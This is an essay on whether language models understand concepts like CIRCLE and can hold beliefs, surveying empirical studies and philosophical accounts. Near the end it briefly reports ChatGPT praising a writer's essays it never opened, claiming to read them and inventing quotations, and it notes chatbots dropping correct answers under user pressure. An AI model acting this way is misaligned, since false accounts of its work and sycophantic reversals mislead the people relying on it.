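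A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, similarly objects that students can memorise definitions to pass exams, and that the study did not give people the same tasks, so nobody knows how much better they would have done. The post also objects that doubling the error rates makes them look larger, but it then halves the rates for generation and editing, which the researchers had not doubled. Mancoridis and colleagues present examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. But they picked these examples for that purpose, and the examples do not show how often people make other mistakes.

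Some of the models' answers may not have been misapplications. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only 9 per cent of the game theory examples but 41 per cent of the forum posts. A payoff table either describes a zero-sum game or does not, but it is harder to tell whether the writer of a post overestimates how much others notice her. The "correct" label for each post was the majority view of three psychologists, and a careful reader could disagree with it without misunderstanding the bias.

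The researchers also considered whether a correct definition alone was too little evidence of understanding. They required correct classifications as well, then checked whether the model could answer ten further questions about the concept. The added requirements helped only modestly, but ten out of ten is a high standard. A model with a 90 per cent chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, will get all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

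Another test measured whether each model's answers were consistent, so it did not depend on the researchers' labels. Nine models generated examples and non-examples of each concept and then, in a separate query, classified what they had generated. On average, the classifications conflicted with the original answers about 11 per cent of the time. The rate was 32 per cent for GPT-4o but under 2 per cent for o3-mini, which its developers had trained to work through intermediate steps before answering.

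The pupil who thinks that circles are the only figures of constant width applies one wrong condition to every shape, so a teacher can work out what the pupil has in mind. But when a model writes a poem as an example of a technique and then denies that the poem is an example of it, no single condition fits both answers. Still, people also produce bad examples and recognise them as bad a moment later, because checking an example is usually easier than inventing one. GPT-4o's answer about "soft" may have been a mistake of this sort.

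### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

Linguists distinguish *competence*, roughly what a speaker knows about a language, from *performance*, what the speaker does with it on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who is tired may lose track of a long sentence without having forgotten any grammar. Millière and Buckner apply the distinction to language models, which may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, or succeed because the question, or one much like it, was in their training data.

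The best-known example is counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". The answer is three, but for a long time leading models often gave the wrong number. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) had GPT-4o count the "r"s in 7,790 words and found that it frequently failed.

The way models take in text explains much of this. Before a model processes a sentence, a program cuts it into *tokens*, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the usual method, byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair, so a common string of letters becomes one token. "Strawberry" may become "str", "aw" and "berry". The model then works with three numerical codes that don't show the letters in each token.

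For this reason, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, compare the failure to a limit of perception rather than of thought. Someone who has only heard the word "strawberry" may be unable to say how many "r"s are in it, even if they can count and know what a letter is. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) describes a way to separate the two kinds of limit. Putting a mark between neighbouring letters makes each letter its own token, so any remaining errors are not due to letters being hidden inside larger tokens.

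*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the most advanced models now give the right number of r's in "strawberry", but that in November 2025 small changes to the question, such as adding an extra "r" to the word or using a made-up word, still caused errors. It also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question. So neither the early wrong answers nor the later right one showed whether models could count.

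The distinction makes some of the potemkin results harder to interpret. One generation task asked for a payoff table with three rows and three columns, no repeated numbers, and a fixed number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. A person who understood Pareto optimality perfectly might get this wrong on a first attempt without pencil and paper. Models that answer at once similarly have to produce the table without any written working.

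Some failures can't be excused this way. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) asked an older model, Llama-3.1-70B, whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive, and told it to assume that they were, read from left to right, and change its answer if it reached a counterexample. The instructions helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences grew longer. People also lose their place in long lists, but they can follow the numbers with a finger. The model had the instructions but couldn't reliably carry them out on long sequences.

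A model can also fail to use information that it contains. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) examined a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as it responded to doctors' descriptions of medical cases. Given a dangerous case and a harmless one, a simple classifier using the model's internal activity would rank the dangerous one as riskier about 98 per cent of the time. Yet the model's own answers detected only 45 per cent of the dangers. Millière and Buckner warn that finding information inside a network does not show that the network uses it. The classifier may have done processing that the model never does, so this gap may not be a case of competence without performance.

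### Newer models and written rules

The models in the potemkin study are several generations old. More recent work has examined how newer models handle a rule or definition they are given, so there is no doubt that they have it.

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), models received four numbered rules and a default action, and were told to apply the first rule whose condition held. GPT-6.1 chose the right action every time when it was given a list of the relevant facts, and 93 per cent of the time when it had to gather them from a record of earlier events. It had correctly identified all the facts that the rules depended on in only 26 of its 86 errors, so most of its mistakes were about what had happened. Similarly, someone who knows what a circle is can misjudge the shape of a plate seen from an angle.

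Other rules have proved harder. *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the complete rules for a database and asked it to classify 100 states as legal or illegal. At its high reasoning setting, the model rejected all 100, although 50 were legal. Its grasp of the rules would have seemed perfect if the test had included only illegal states. In follow-up tests, the model's checks were incomplete or misstated what made a state legal, so its errors began when it turned the written rules into checks.

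A supplied definition may also conflict with the concept a model has already learned. Li (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, took three sets of categories that political scientists use to sort texts and swapped the definitions among the category names. Models rarely followed the new definitions, and further training on the data strengthened their association of each name with its original definition.

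*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), however, found that models did respond to definitions when identifying hateful or toxic messages. They flagged more or fewer messages depending on how broad the definition was, and they were as confident with an unsuitable definition as with a suitable one. This is compatible with Li's result, because a narrower definition of toxicity only adjusts the concept that a model already associates with the word, while Li's exchange requires the model to set that concept aside. People also have trouble doing this, as the Israeli teachers did when their image of a triangle conflicted with their definition. But in an experiment like Li's, the whole task is to follow the definition, and a person who understood the instructions would at least try to do so.

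In these tests, a strong model applied short, explicit rules without error once the facts were settled. Most of the remaining errors came from misreading the case, misinterpreting complicated rules, or failing to give up a familiar meaning for a new one. The tests do not repeat the potemkin study, and they differ too much to yield a single error rate for current models.

### Shapes

Circles would be a good subject for such tests, because a model can state the geometric definition and anyone can measure what it draws. *3DCodeEdit* (2026) runs a similar test with three-dimensional shapes. It gives a model a program that produces a shape, and the model has to rewrite the program to change the shape as instructed. On 312 of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) met all the requirements 30 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 (released September 2026) met them 68 per cent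 of the time.

Almost all the programs ran and produced a picture (96 per cent for the older model and 99 per cent for the newer one), so the failures were mostly failures to make the right shape. Some may have come from misreading the instruction or the original program, and these do not count against a model's grasp of shape. But a success is better evidence of that grasp than stating a definition, because the model has to work out what an instruction implies for a particular object.

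The essay *Can a text-only model ever understand things the way we see?* asks whether a model that had only encountered text could answer every question about a circle and, if so, whether it would understand circles as a sighted person does. An optimist in the essay answers yes to both questions, and a sceptic answers no to both. A pluralist thinks the model could get every answer right while representing circles quite differently, much as mathematicians calculate the volume of a four-dimensional sphere they cannot picture.

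The sceptic appeals to the regress of definitions, which people can escape by seeing and touching things. The optimist replies with a small experiment. Suppose a simple network receives only the words "north", "east", "south" and "west", and learns to respond to each with one of its two neighbours on the compass. It would represent the four words at right angles to one another and in the right order, even with no experience of space.

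This shows that text can carry the structure of a spatial arrangement. Text can't carry everything about it, since the training data would be exactly the same if "east" and "west" changed places throughout. This may not matter for the concept CIRCLE, because a mirror image of a circle is still a circle. Many current models also train on images, so what a model can learn from text alone no longer settles what language models in general can do.

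### Judging sentences

A linguist who wants to know whether a sentence is grammatical can ask a speaker. Researchers can ask a language model the same question, and they can also look at the probabilities it assigns. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English agreement gives "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A grammatical sentence may be improbable because it is about something unusual, so it is important to compare two sentences that differ in a single feature.

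Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared the two kinds of evidence in 21 open models. For sentences *s*₁ and *s*₂, a model's preference is

> *d* = log *P*(*s*₁) − log *P*(*s*₂),

which is positive when the model finds *s*₁ more probable. If the model answers questions about the sentences by consulting its own knowledge, its answers should match its own values of *d*. But a match would not be enough to show this, because two models that have both learned English will mostly agree. The researchers therefore asked whether a model's answers predict its own preferences better than those of a second model with nearly identical knowledge. They concluded that the models were not introspecting, and that what a model says about sentences is not a reliable report of what it has learned about them.

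The earlier paper *Looking Inward* (2024) was more encouraging. It argued that models trained to predict their own behaviour can predict that behaviour somewhat better than other models can. But it found that this advantage disappeared on some tasks, including those that required predicting a long answer, and that the training did not clearly improve other kinds of self-knowledge.

With grammar, then, a model can follow a rule in practice but give wrong answers when asked about it, like the child and unlike the memorising pupil. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measured how much less accurate models are when asked about sentences than when judged by the probabilities they assign to them. In the languages with the most training text, the difference fell from about 23 percentage points to 4 as the Gemma 3 models grew larger. In languages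 with little or no such text, the difference stayed small because even the probabilities were little better than guesses, so the models had hardly any knowledge of grammar that their answers could fail to reflect.

Judging sentences is the simplest kind of metalinguistic performance. Begus and colleagues (2023), in *Large Linguistic Models*, define metalinguistic performance as the ability to generate analyses of language data, and argue that models have become good enough for linguists to test this ability in complex cases. For "The child saw the man with the telescope", an analysis would set out two structures, one in which the child uses the telescope and one in which the man has it. A model may produce such an analysis by drawing on the linguistics textbooks in its training data, without examining its own processing of the sentence. People who have studied grammar do much the same, and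 their analysis can be correct without describing what goes on in their heads.

### What a recited definition is evidence for

Reciting a definition is evidence of being able to use a concept only if people who can use the concept are more likely to produce the definition than people who can't. Suppose half the pupils in a class can recognise cardioids, and half of those pupils, but none of the others, can define them. Learning that a pupil can define a cardioid then raises the probability that the pupil can recognise one from 50 per cent to 100 per cent.

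The models in the potemkin study defined nearly everything, so their definitions could not separate the concepts they could use from the ones they couldn't. Let *D* mean that a model defines a concept correctly and *U* that it can use the concept. By Bayes' theorem,

> *P*(*U* given *D*) = *P*(*D* given *U*) × *P*(*U*) / *P*(*D*).

The probability of a correct definition, *P*(*D*), was 0.942. The probability of a correct definition given that the model can use the concept, *P*(*D* given *U*), cannot be more than 1. So if a model could use half of the concepts, a correct definition of one would raise the probability that it could use that concept from 50 per cent to at most 53 per cent (0.5 / 0.942 ≈ 0.53).

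*KoAGE* (2026) tested models on newly coined Korean words. For words already in use when training ended, supplying a definition raised scores by 5.3 percentage points if the model could not define the word on its own, but by only 0.2 points if it could. This suggests that the models that could define a word were already using what the definition contained, or at least that lacking the definition was not what limited their scores.

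A rule that nobody has written down is an even better test, because a model cannot have memorised it. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), models and people played text games in which they had to discover hidden rules. Those who were better at stating the rules also tended to play more efficiently. The correlation was 0.54 for models and 0.85 for people, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. So stating a rule was some evidence of being able to act on it, and seemingly stronger evidence in people than in models.

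Reciting a familiar definition may not even show that a model can tell it from a wrong one. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models could recognise when a term was in the wrong context, but sometimes rejected correct definitions and failed to notice when a definition was incomplete. A model that produces the geometer's sentence has learned how people define "circle". Testing whether it can apply the definition requires a case that the sentence does not settle.

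For example, the points (1, 7), (5, 5), (7, 1) and (−5, 5) lie on one circle, because each is √50 from (0, 0). If the last point moves to (−5, 6), no circle passes through all four. A model that answers correctly for many such sets of points, and can identify which point to move and where, is using the condition in the definition, whether or not it was first asked to state the definition.

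## When a language model may be credited with a belief

A language model's inability to define a circle would not prevent it from believing that something is a circle, and reciting the definition does not show that it has such a belief. Whether a model has beliefs depends on other conditions, and philosophers disagree about what they are.

Suppose an engineer measures forty points on the edge of a metal part, gives a model the coordinates and asks what shape the part is. The measurements are slightly inexact, so the answer depends on whether the small irregularities matter. The model outputs, "This figure is a circle." Accounts of belief set different conditions for saying that the model believes this.

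### Knowing only which words follow which

Some people would say that a model has no such belief, because it knows only which words follow which. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan gives a careful version of this view in *Talking About Large Language Models*. In a passage quoted by Herrmann and Levinstein in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), he writes that a bare model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction." He points out that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. By the same reasoning, knowing that "circle" is likely to follow "This figure is a" is not the same as knowing that the figure is a circle. Shanahan's caution applies mainly to the bare model, and he thinks words like "believes" become more suitable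 as engineers build models into systems that can check their statements against the world.

Taken literally, the claim implies that the model has beliefs about words, for example that "circle" is likely to come next. That belief contains the concept WORD, which linguists do not agree on how to define. It is therefore inconsistent to deny the model beliefs about circles because it lacks a definition but grant it beliefs about words. Beliefs about words are not even the obvious ones to grant, because a model processes tokens, many of which are only parts of words. If handling text is enough to give the model the concept WORD, we need a reason why handling coordinates could not give it the concept CIRCLE.

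Perhaps "knows" is only a figure of speech here, as when someone says that a thermostat knows the room is cold. If so, the model has no beliefs about words, circles or anything else. This position is consistent, but it needs an argument other than the model's lack of definitions.

The fact that a language model was trained to predict text does not imply that it lacks beliefs, as Millière and Buckner pointed out. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, compare the inference to denying that a hundred-dollar note is valuable because it is just dyed linen and cotton. Herrmann and Levinstein add that evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet humans keep track of many truths. A model might likewise keep track of truths because doing so helps it predict text.

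*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, describes a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without a board or the rules. The researchers then trained a *probe*, a separate program, to read information from the network's internal activity. The probe could tell whether each of the sixty-four squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers excluded from training every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the model played those games just as well as the others. Later work suggested that it chose moves by thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. So a model that learns only from sequences can represent what the sequences are about, though it may reason about it in a disorderly way.

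Grzankowski and colleagues argue that "it is only predicting the next token" would make talk of belief unnecessary only if the two explanations competed and the one about tokens were better. A description of a child's neurons does not compete with the explanation that the child put the plate in the pile because it looked like a circle. The explanation about tokens is also uninformative, since it would fit equally well if the model had called the metal part a square. If we instead credit the model with the belief that the part is a circle, we can predict that it will calculate the perimeter from the diameter and advise the engineer to order a round lid. Grzankowski and colleagues allow that training sometimes explains a behaviour without appeal to a mental state. When a model writes that it is in pain, for example, the many human descriptions of pain in its training data may be enough to explain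 it.

### Dispositions and readiness to act

In 2002 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposed that to believe something is to fit, closely enough, a set of dispositions that people associate with the belief, including dispositions to act, think and feel. Someone who believes that the part is a circle will tend to say so when asked, infer that it has no corners, choose a round lid for it, and feel surprised if it jams in a round hole. Being able to define a circle is at most one disposition among many, so a person can lack it and still fit the set closely enough to have the belief.

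Schwitzgebel allows for in-between cases, in which a person has some of the dispositions and lacks others. There may then be no further fact about whether the person really has the belief, and it is more informative to describe which dispositions the person has. The model in the example would be such a case, since it can draw the inferences and write a program to cut the lid, but nobody knows whether a model can feel surprised. The same answer applies to toddlers and forgetful adults, which is a reply to anyone who finds it evasive.

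Other philosophers accept *interpretationism*. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and is best explained by them. The view attributes the two together because a belief about the part's shape leads to no particular action by itself. Someone will make the lid round if they want it to fit, but not if they want it to jam. On this view, the model can have the belief about the circle only if it is also trying to bring something about.

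A chatbot may act only by producing text, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why a person confined to text should lack beliefs. Models also control robots now, and coding agents plan their work, write programs, test them and try again when they fail. If an agent designed a lid for the part, found in a simulation that the lid jammed, and went back to check the measurements, it would be natural to say that it had believed the part was a circle and had begun to doubt it.

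Goldstein and Levinstein mention several complications. The user sets the agent's goal, many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and training may leave a model with competing tendencies rather than an ordered set of goals. The first two do not seem decisive. An employee who designs a lid only because a customer ordered it still has beliefs about the lid, and so does a person who will forget it by the next day.

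The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a state is a belief only if the believer can change it in response to strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can meet this condition even though its weights normally stay fixed once training ends, because it can learn from what it reads in a conversation, though it may forget it afterwards. For example, if the engineer added a forty-first point well inside the others, the model could withdraw its answer.

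Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answer. If a model agrees that a part is a circle when an engineer suggests a circle, and that it is a square when the engineer suggests a square, it is hard to say what the model believes. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and says things it does not believe. The second reply is worth considering only if there is some way to find out what a model believes apart from what it says on one occasion.

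### Predicting a model's decisions from one number

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for a stable degree of belief behind many different answers. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them, and judged whether a particular player was the werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would have the higher average result.

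For each case, every model answered sixteen separate questions. Three asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief about the case, could account for all sixteen answers. If *P* is the probability that a model says yes to decision *j*, their formula is

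> log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ log(*z* / (1 − *z*)), with *b*ⱼ greater than 0.

Each question has its own numbers *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ, which stay the same from case to case. Only *z* changes, and a higher *z* makes a yes more likely on every decision. If a model's answers to the sixteen questions were largely unrelated, no choice of *z* would fit them.

For new cases, the researchers inferred *z* from the judgements of likelihood and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

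Twelve of the decisions tested whether a model treats equivalent problems alike. Suppose a bet wins *r* points if an event happens and loses one point if it does not. If the event has probability *p*, the average gain is

> *rp* − (1 − *p*),

which is positive when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). With *r* = 2, the bet is worth taking if the event is more than 33.3 per cent likely. The researchers also posed the same problem by telling the model to act above 33.3 per cent, and by telling it that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models used different cut-offs for these three versions, and often wanted to be surer before placing a bet. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. Their decisions also remained predictable when the researchers had fitted the formula to other versions of the problem or to other subjects.

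These results partly answer the worry about instability, at least for strong models and for questions with two possible answers. They also bear on the suggestion that each conversation is a separate agent. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about the same case five times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them, so the degree of belief seems to belong partly to the model and partly to the conversation.

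A critic can accept all of this and still deny that models have beliefs, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, because a single number would also perfectly predict the behavior of sixteen lamps wired to the width gauge of a coin machine. The models did more than the lamps, because they followed instructions in ordinary English, including kinds of instruction that the formula had not been fitted to. But the coin machine illustrates a gap in the experiment, which can show that one quantity underlies a model's answers without showing which concept that quantity involves.

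Suppose the researchers repeated the study with metal parts and asked how likely each part was to be a circle, whether to bet on it and whether to ship it with a round lid. A model that checked only whether a part was equally wide in every direction would give coherent answers. To discover that its answers were not about circles, the researchers would have to include some Reuleaux triangles, which are equally wide in every direction but are not circles.

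### Looking for the belief inside the model

On another view, having a belief requires an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein recommended looking for such states because, in 2024, they thought models' behaviour too limited to reveal beliefs. Economists find out how confident people are by offering them bets, but a model cannot collect its winnings and may not want them. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter every number in the network. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking for an internal mark of truth, which the model attaches to some sentences and not others and uses in deciding what to write. They give four standards for such a mark, all of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

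- **Accuracy:** the marks are mostly right on subjects where the model ought to know the answers.
- **Coherence:** "this figure is a circle" and "this figure is not a circle" get opposite marks, and rephrasing a sentence makes no difference.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading the marks works for circles, cities and plants.
- **Use:** the model relies on the marks, so that altering one changes what it writes in the way a change of belief would.

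None of the standards mentions definitions. Accuracy alone is not enough, as Herrmann and Levinstein had found when they tested an earlier probe. It distinguished true sentences about common facts from false ones more than 80 per cent of the time, but its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added sentences containing "not". The probe had evidently picked up something that was only correlated with truth in the original sentences. Adding negations is easy, but other properties, such as being something most people believe, are harder to separate from truth. For example, most people would call a very slightly oval lid a circle, so a probe might respond to what people would say about shapes rather than to the shapes themselves.

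Researchers can test whether a model uses the mark by changing it and observing how the model behaves. If they change the mark for "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false, a model that relies on it should stop recommending an umbrella on a rainy day. If they do the same for "this part is a circle", the agent should stop designing a round lid.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that a state could meet all four standards and still not be a belief. It might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman called an *acceptance*, which means treating something as true for some practical purpose. An engineer estimating how much paint a pipe needs may accept that its cross-section is a circle, while knowing that it is slightly oval, but will not accept this when choosing a seal for high pressure. The engineer's belief about the pipe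 is the same in both cases, but a mistake with the seal would do more harm. To distinguish belief from acceptance, researchers have to see how a model behaves when they vary the evidence and the harm an error would do, and a probe that sorts sentences into true and false does not test this.

Friedman and Duede conclude that claims about internal states need to start from behaviour in many different situations. They draw a comparison with research on electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Researchers at first applied signals to the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that such signals were mainly for communication and that prey produced much more local ones. When they applied local signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. For a chatbot, varying the situation mostly means changing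 parts of the conversation, such as the instructions, the wording of the request, the tools available and the earlier messages.

Smolin and Wilder's study does some of this, since a single degree of belief predicted the strong models' decisions under four different penalties for error. We would expect this result if the penalties changed how sure a model had to be before acting but didn't change its belief. But the penalties were only points in a prompt, and each decision was separate. It would be more convincing if an agent kept the same view of the metal part throughout a long project in which mistakes had consequences. Researchers could then use the agent's behaviour to look for the internal state responsible, and test whether they had found it by altering that state and seeing whether the behaviour changed accordingly.

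### Truth as the standard for belief

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) grant that a model has internal states that represent the world, but ask whether any of them are beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. A geometer who supposes for the sake of a proof that a figure is a circle has not made a mistake if it is actually an oval.

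A *pretrained* model has learned only to predict text, and Hofweber and colleagues argue that the only standard its states have to meet is helping it predict well. Suppose most writers in the training data called the fifty-pence coin a circle. A model that represented the coin as a circle might predict their sentences very well. The representation would be false but would still meet that standard, so it would not be a belief.

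Engineers usually train a model further, and this *fine-tuning* can give its states a new purpose. If people rate its answers partly for truthfulness, training can select the states that lead to true answers. A camera or pretraining on text chosen because it was true could also connect a model to the truth. Hofweber and colleagues therefore think that models that are only pretrained generally lack beliefs, but fine-tuned ones may well have them.

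They admit that human ratings reward what the raters think is true. If the raters shared the pupil's definition of a circle, they would reward the model for calling a Reuleaux triangle a circle. This does not seem to rule out crediting the model with beliefs, because a pupil whose teacher was wrong about circles would still have beliefs about them. It would be more worrying if raters rewarded answers for being pleasant. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) cite evidence that non-expert raters often prefer a convincing answer that supports a user's mistake to one that corrects it.

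The argument about pretrained models may also count against human beliefs, since natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not the states of those brains were true. If truth can still be the standard for human states because they helped by keeping track of the world, it could also be the standard for the states of a pretrained model that predicts text by keeping track of what the text is about. Hofweber and colleagues reply that a simpler, false picture of the world would serve such a model just as well if it predicted the text. But some false pictures have served humans well too, so the distinction between pretrained and fine-tuned models is probably less sharp than they suggest.

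For models that do have beliefs, they propose a way to measure how strong a belief is. You ask the model whether something is the case and add up the probabilities of all the ways it might agree, such as "yes" and "indeed". Call this total *A*, and let *D* be the total for all the ways it might disagree. The strength of the belief is

> *A* / (*A* + *D*).

If the model has a 0.6 probability of agreeing that the figure is a circle, a 0.2 probability of disagreeing, and otherwise avoids the question, the strength of its belief is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. This measures only what the model is inclined to answer, so it would fail for a model that had learned to lie. Smolin and Wilder found some support for asking a model directly for its probability. For the best models, using only the stated probability to predict the model's other answers lost less than a tenth of the predictive power of the full set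 of answers.

### Borrowing a concept by deference

Burge's patient can have beliefs about arthritis because doctors know what arthritis is and he is ready to let them correct him. Patrick Butlin argues in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* that a chatbot might borrow concepts in the same way. He denies that a bare language model can understand talk about concrete things, because all its tasks are about language. But he thinks a chatbot with tasks that concern the rest of the world, such as booking a table, can share the concepts of the people whose language it uses, even if it has never perceived anything.

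Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen draw on the same tradition in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* Someone who has only heard the name "Gödel" can use it to talk about the logician, because the name has passed from speaker to speaker since people first used it for him. The words in a model's training data have similar histories. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a model's words may be meaningful as long as the model is part of our linguistic community, whether or not it has a mind.

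The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that models cannot learn meaning from text. They imagined a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns to imitate the messages but could not pick out the things the islanders mention if it saw them. Cappelen and Dever reply that requiring speakers to have this ability is far too strict, since most people who talk about Gödel could not have picked him out of a crowd.

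A model may acquire the concept CIRCLE more easily than GÖDEL or ARTHRITIS. A model that reads only text never observes a swollen joint, but the engineer's list of coordinates gives it the shape of the part directly. If it can tell circles from other figures in such lists, it may not need to depend on other people for the concept.

Critics object that only a speaker can borrow a word. Stone and Stojnić name Anandi Hattiangadi, Anders Schoubye, Gary Ostertag and Lisa Titus among those who doubt that chatbots' outputs mean anything. The doubt rests on a widely held view that meaningful speech requires an intention to communicate, which chatbots may lack. Stone and Stojnić disagree, but they do not credit chatbots with intentions. They think the conventions of English are enough to give a chatbot's sentence its ordinary meaning. If they are right, a chatbot's sentence "This figure is a circle"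 can be true of the part even if nothing in the chatbot amounts to believing it, just as the word "round" printed on a box can be true of the lid inside.

So neither the meaning of a model's words nor deference settles whether the model has beliefs. Peacocke's conditions for attributing a belief to someone with incomplete understanding include willingness to assert a sentence *sincerely*, which means saying what one believes. Deference helped to determine which concept the patient's existing beliefs contained. It could do the same for a model that already had beliefs, but it could not give a model beliefs.

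It is also unclear how far chatbots defer in the relevant sense. In Cappelen and Dever's example, ChatGPT attributes the book *The Varieties of Reference* to John McDowell. When a user points out that Gareth Evans wrote it, ChatGPT acknowledges the mistake and names Evans from then on. But Stone and Stojnić also cite research in which chatbots frequently gave up correct answers when users challenged them. The patient accepts the doctor's correction because doctors know about arthritis, and he would not accept the opposite correction from a child. If a model drops its verdict on the metal part because a user insists that the part is a square, it is adjusting to the user, not to a shared standard for what counts as a circle. A model that kept its verdict when a user was plainly wrong, and gave it up when shown a good reason, would be much more like the patient.

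### Full and modest attribution

Cappelen and Dever think that models like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, intentions and plans, as people do. They start from what they take to be a plain observation, that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They argue that anything that reliably gives correct answers about a topic knows things about it, and that whatever it knows, it also believes. So a model that reliably answers questions about circles correctly has beliefs about circles. They also argue that answering a question is an action, and that actions require intentions and goals.

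Hofweber and colleagues question the step from correct answers to knowledge. People can learn from tracks in the snow which animals live nearby, but the snow knows nothing about animals. The comparison slightly understates what models can do, because snow cannot work out an answer to a question that nobody has asked before. But it shows that something can be a reliable source of information without having beliefs, so anyone defending that step has to say what the model does that the snow does not.

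Cappelen and Dever would answer that we can simply see that ChatGPT answers questions, and that we should trust this more than any philosophical theory of answering. But appearances in a conversation can mislead. Stone and Stojnić describe an exchange from 2025 in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. Without opening them, it praised them, assured her it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had not written. Cappelen and Dever point out that people make things up too, and that nobody concludes that children have no minds because they invent things. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks one such failure proves that a model has no beliefs, but it does not show that we can trust what we seem to see, because ChatGPT had looked just like a reader giving an opinion. Similarly, if a model tells the engineer that it has checked all forty points,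 this is weak evidence that it has.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend a more modest position. They think people's readiness to describe models as believing things is some evidence that the description is right, though scientific findings can overturn it. They limit this position to undemanding states, which on some accounts include beliefs and desires, and are much more cautious about conscious experience. Following Fodor, they say that a system has an *F-belief*, a lean kind of belief, if it has an internal state that can be true or false and that plays the causal role we expect of a belief. Human beliefs may involve more. For example, people often feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against what they believe, and some theorists think this discomfort is part of believing.

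Grzankowski and colleagues hold that F-belief is a real kind of mental state and not just a label invented for models. This is their reply to the objection that the claim is trivial, since we can always find a model with "beliefs" if we require little enough of a belief. The reply will be more convincing if F-belief also helps to explain what animals and small children do.

The model that examined the metal part would have an F-belief that the part is a circle if some internal state with that content led it to give its answer and design a round lid. The same state should lead it to expect the lid to turn freely on the part. If the engineer then reported that the lid had jammed, the model should doubt that the part is a circle and ask for more measurements.
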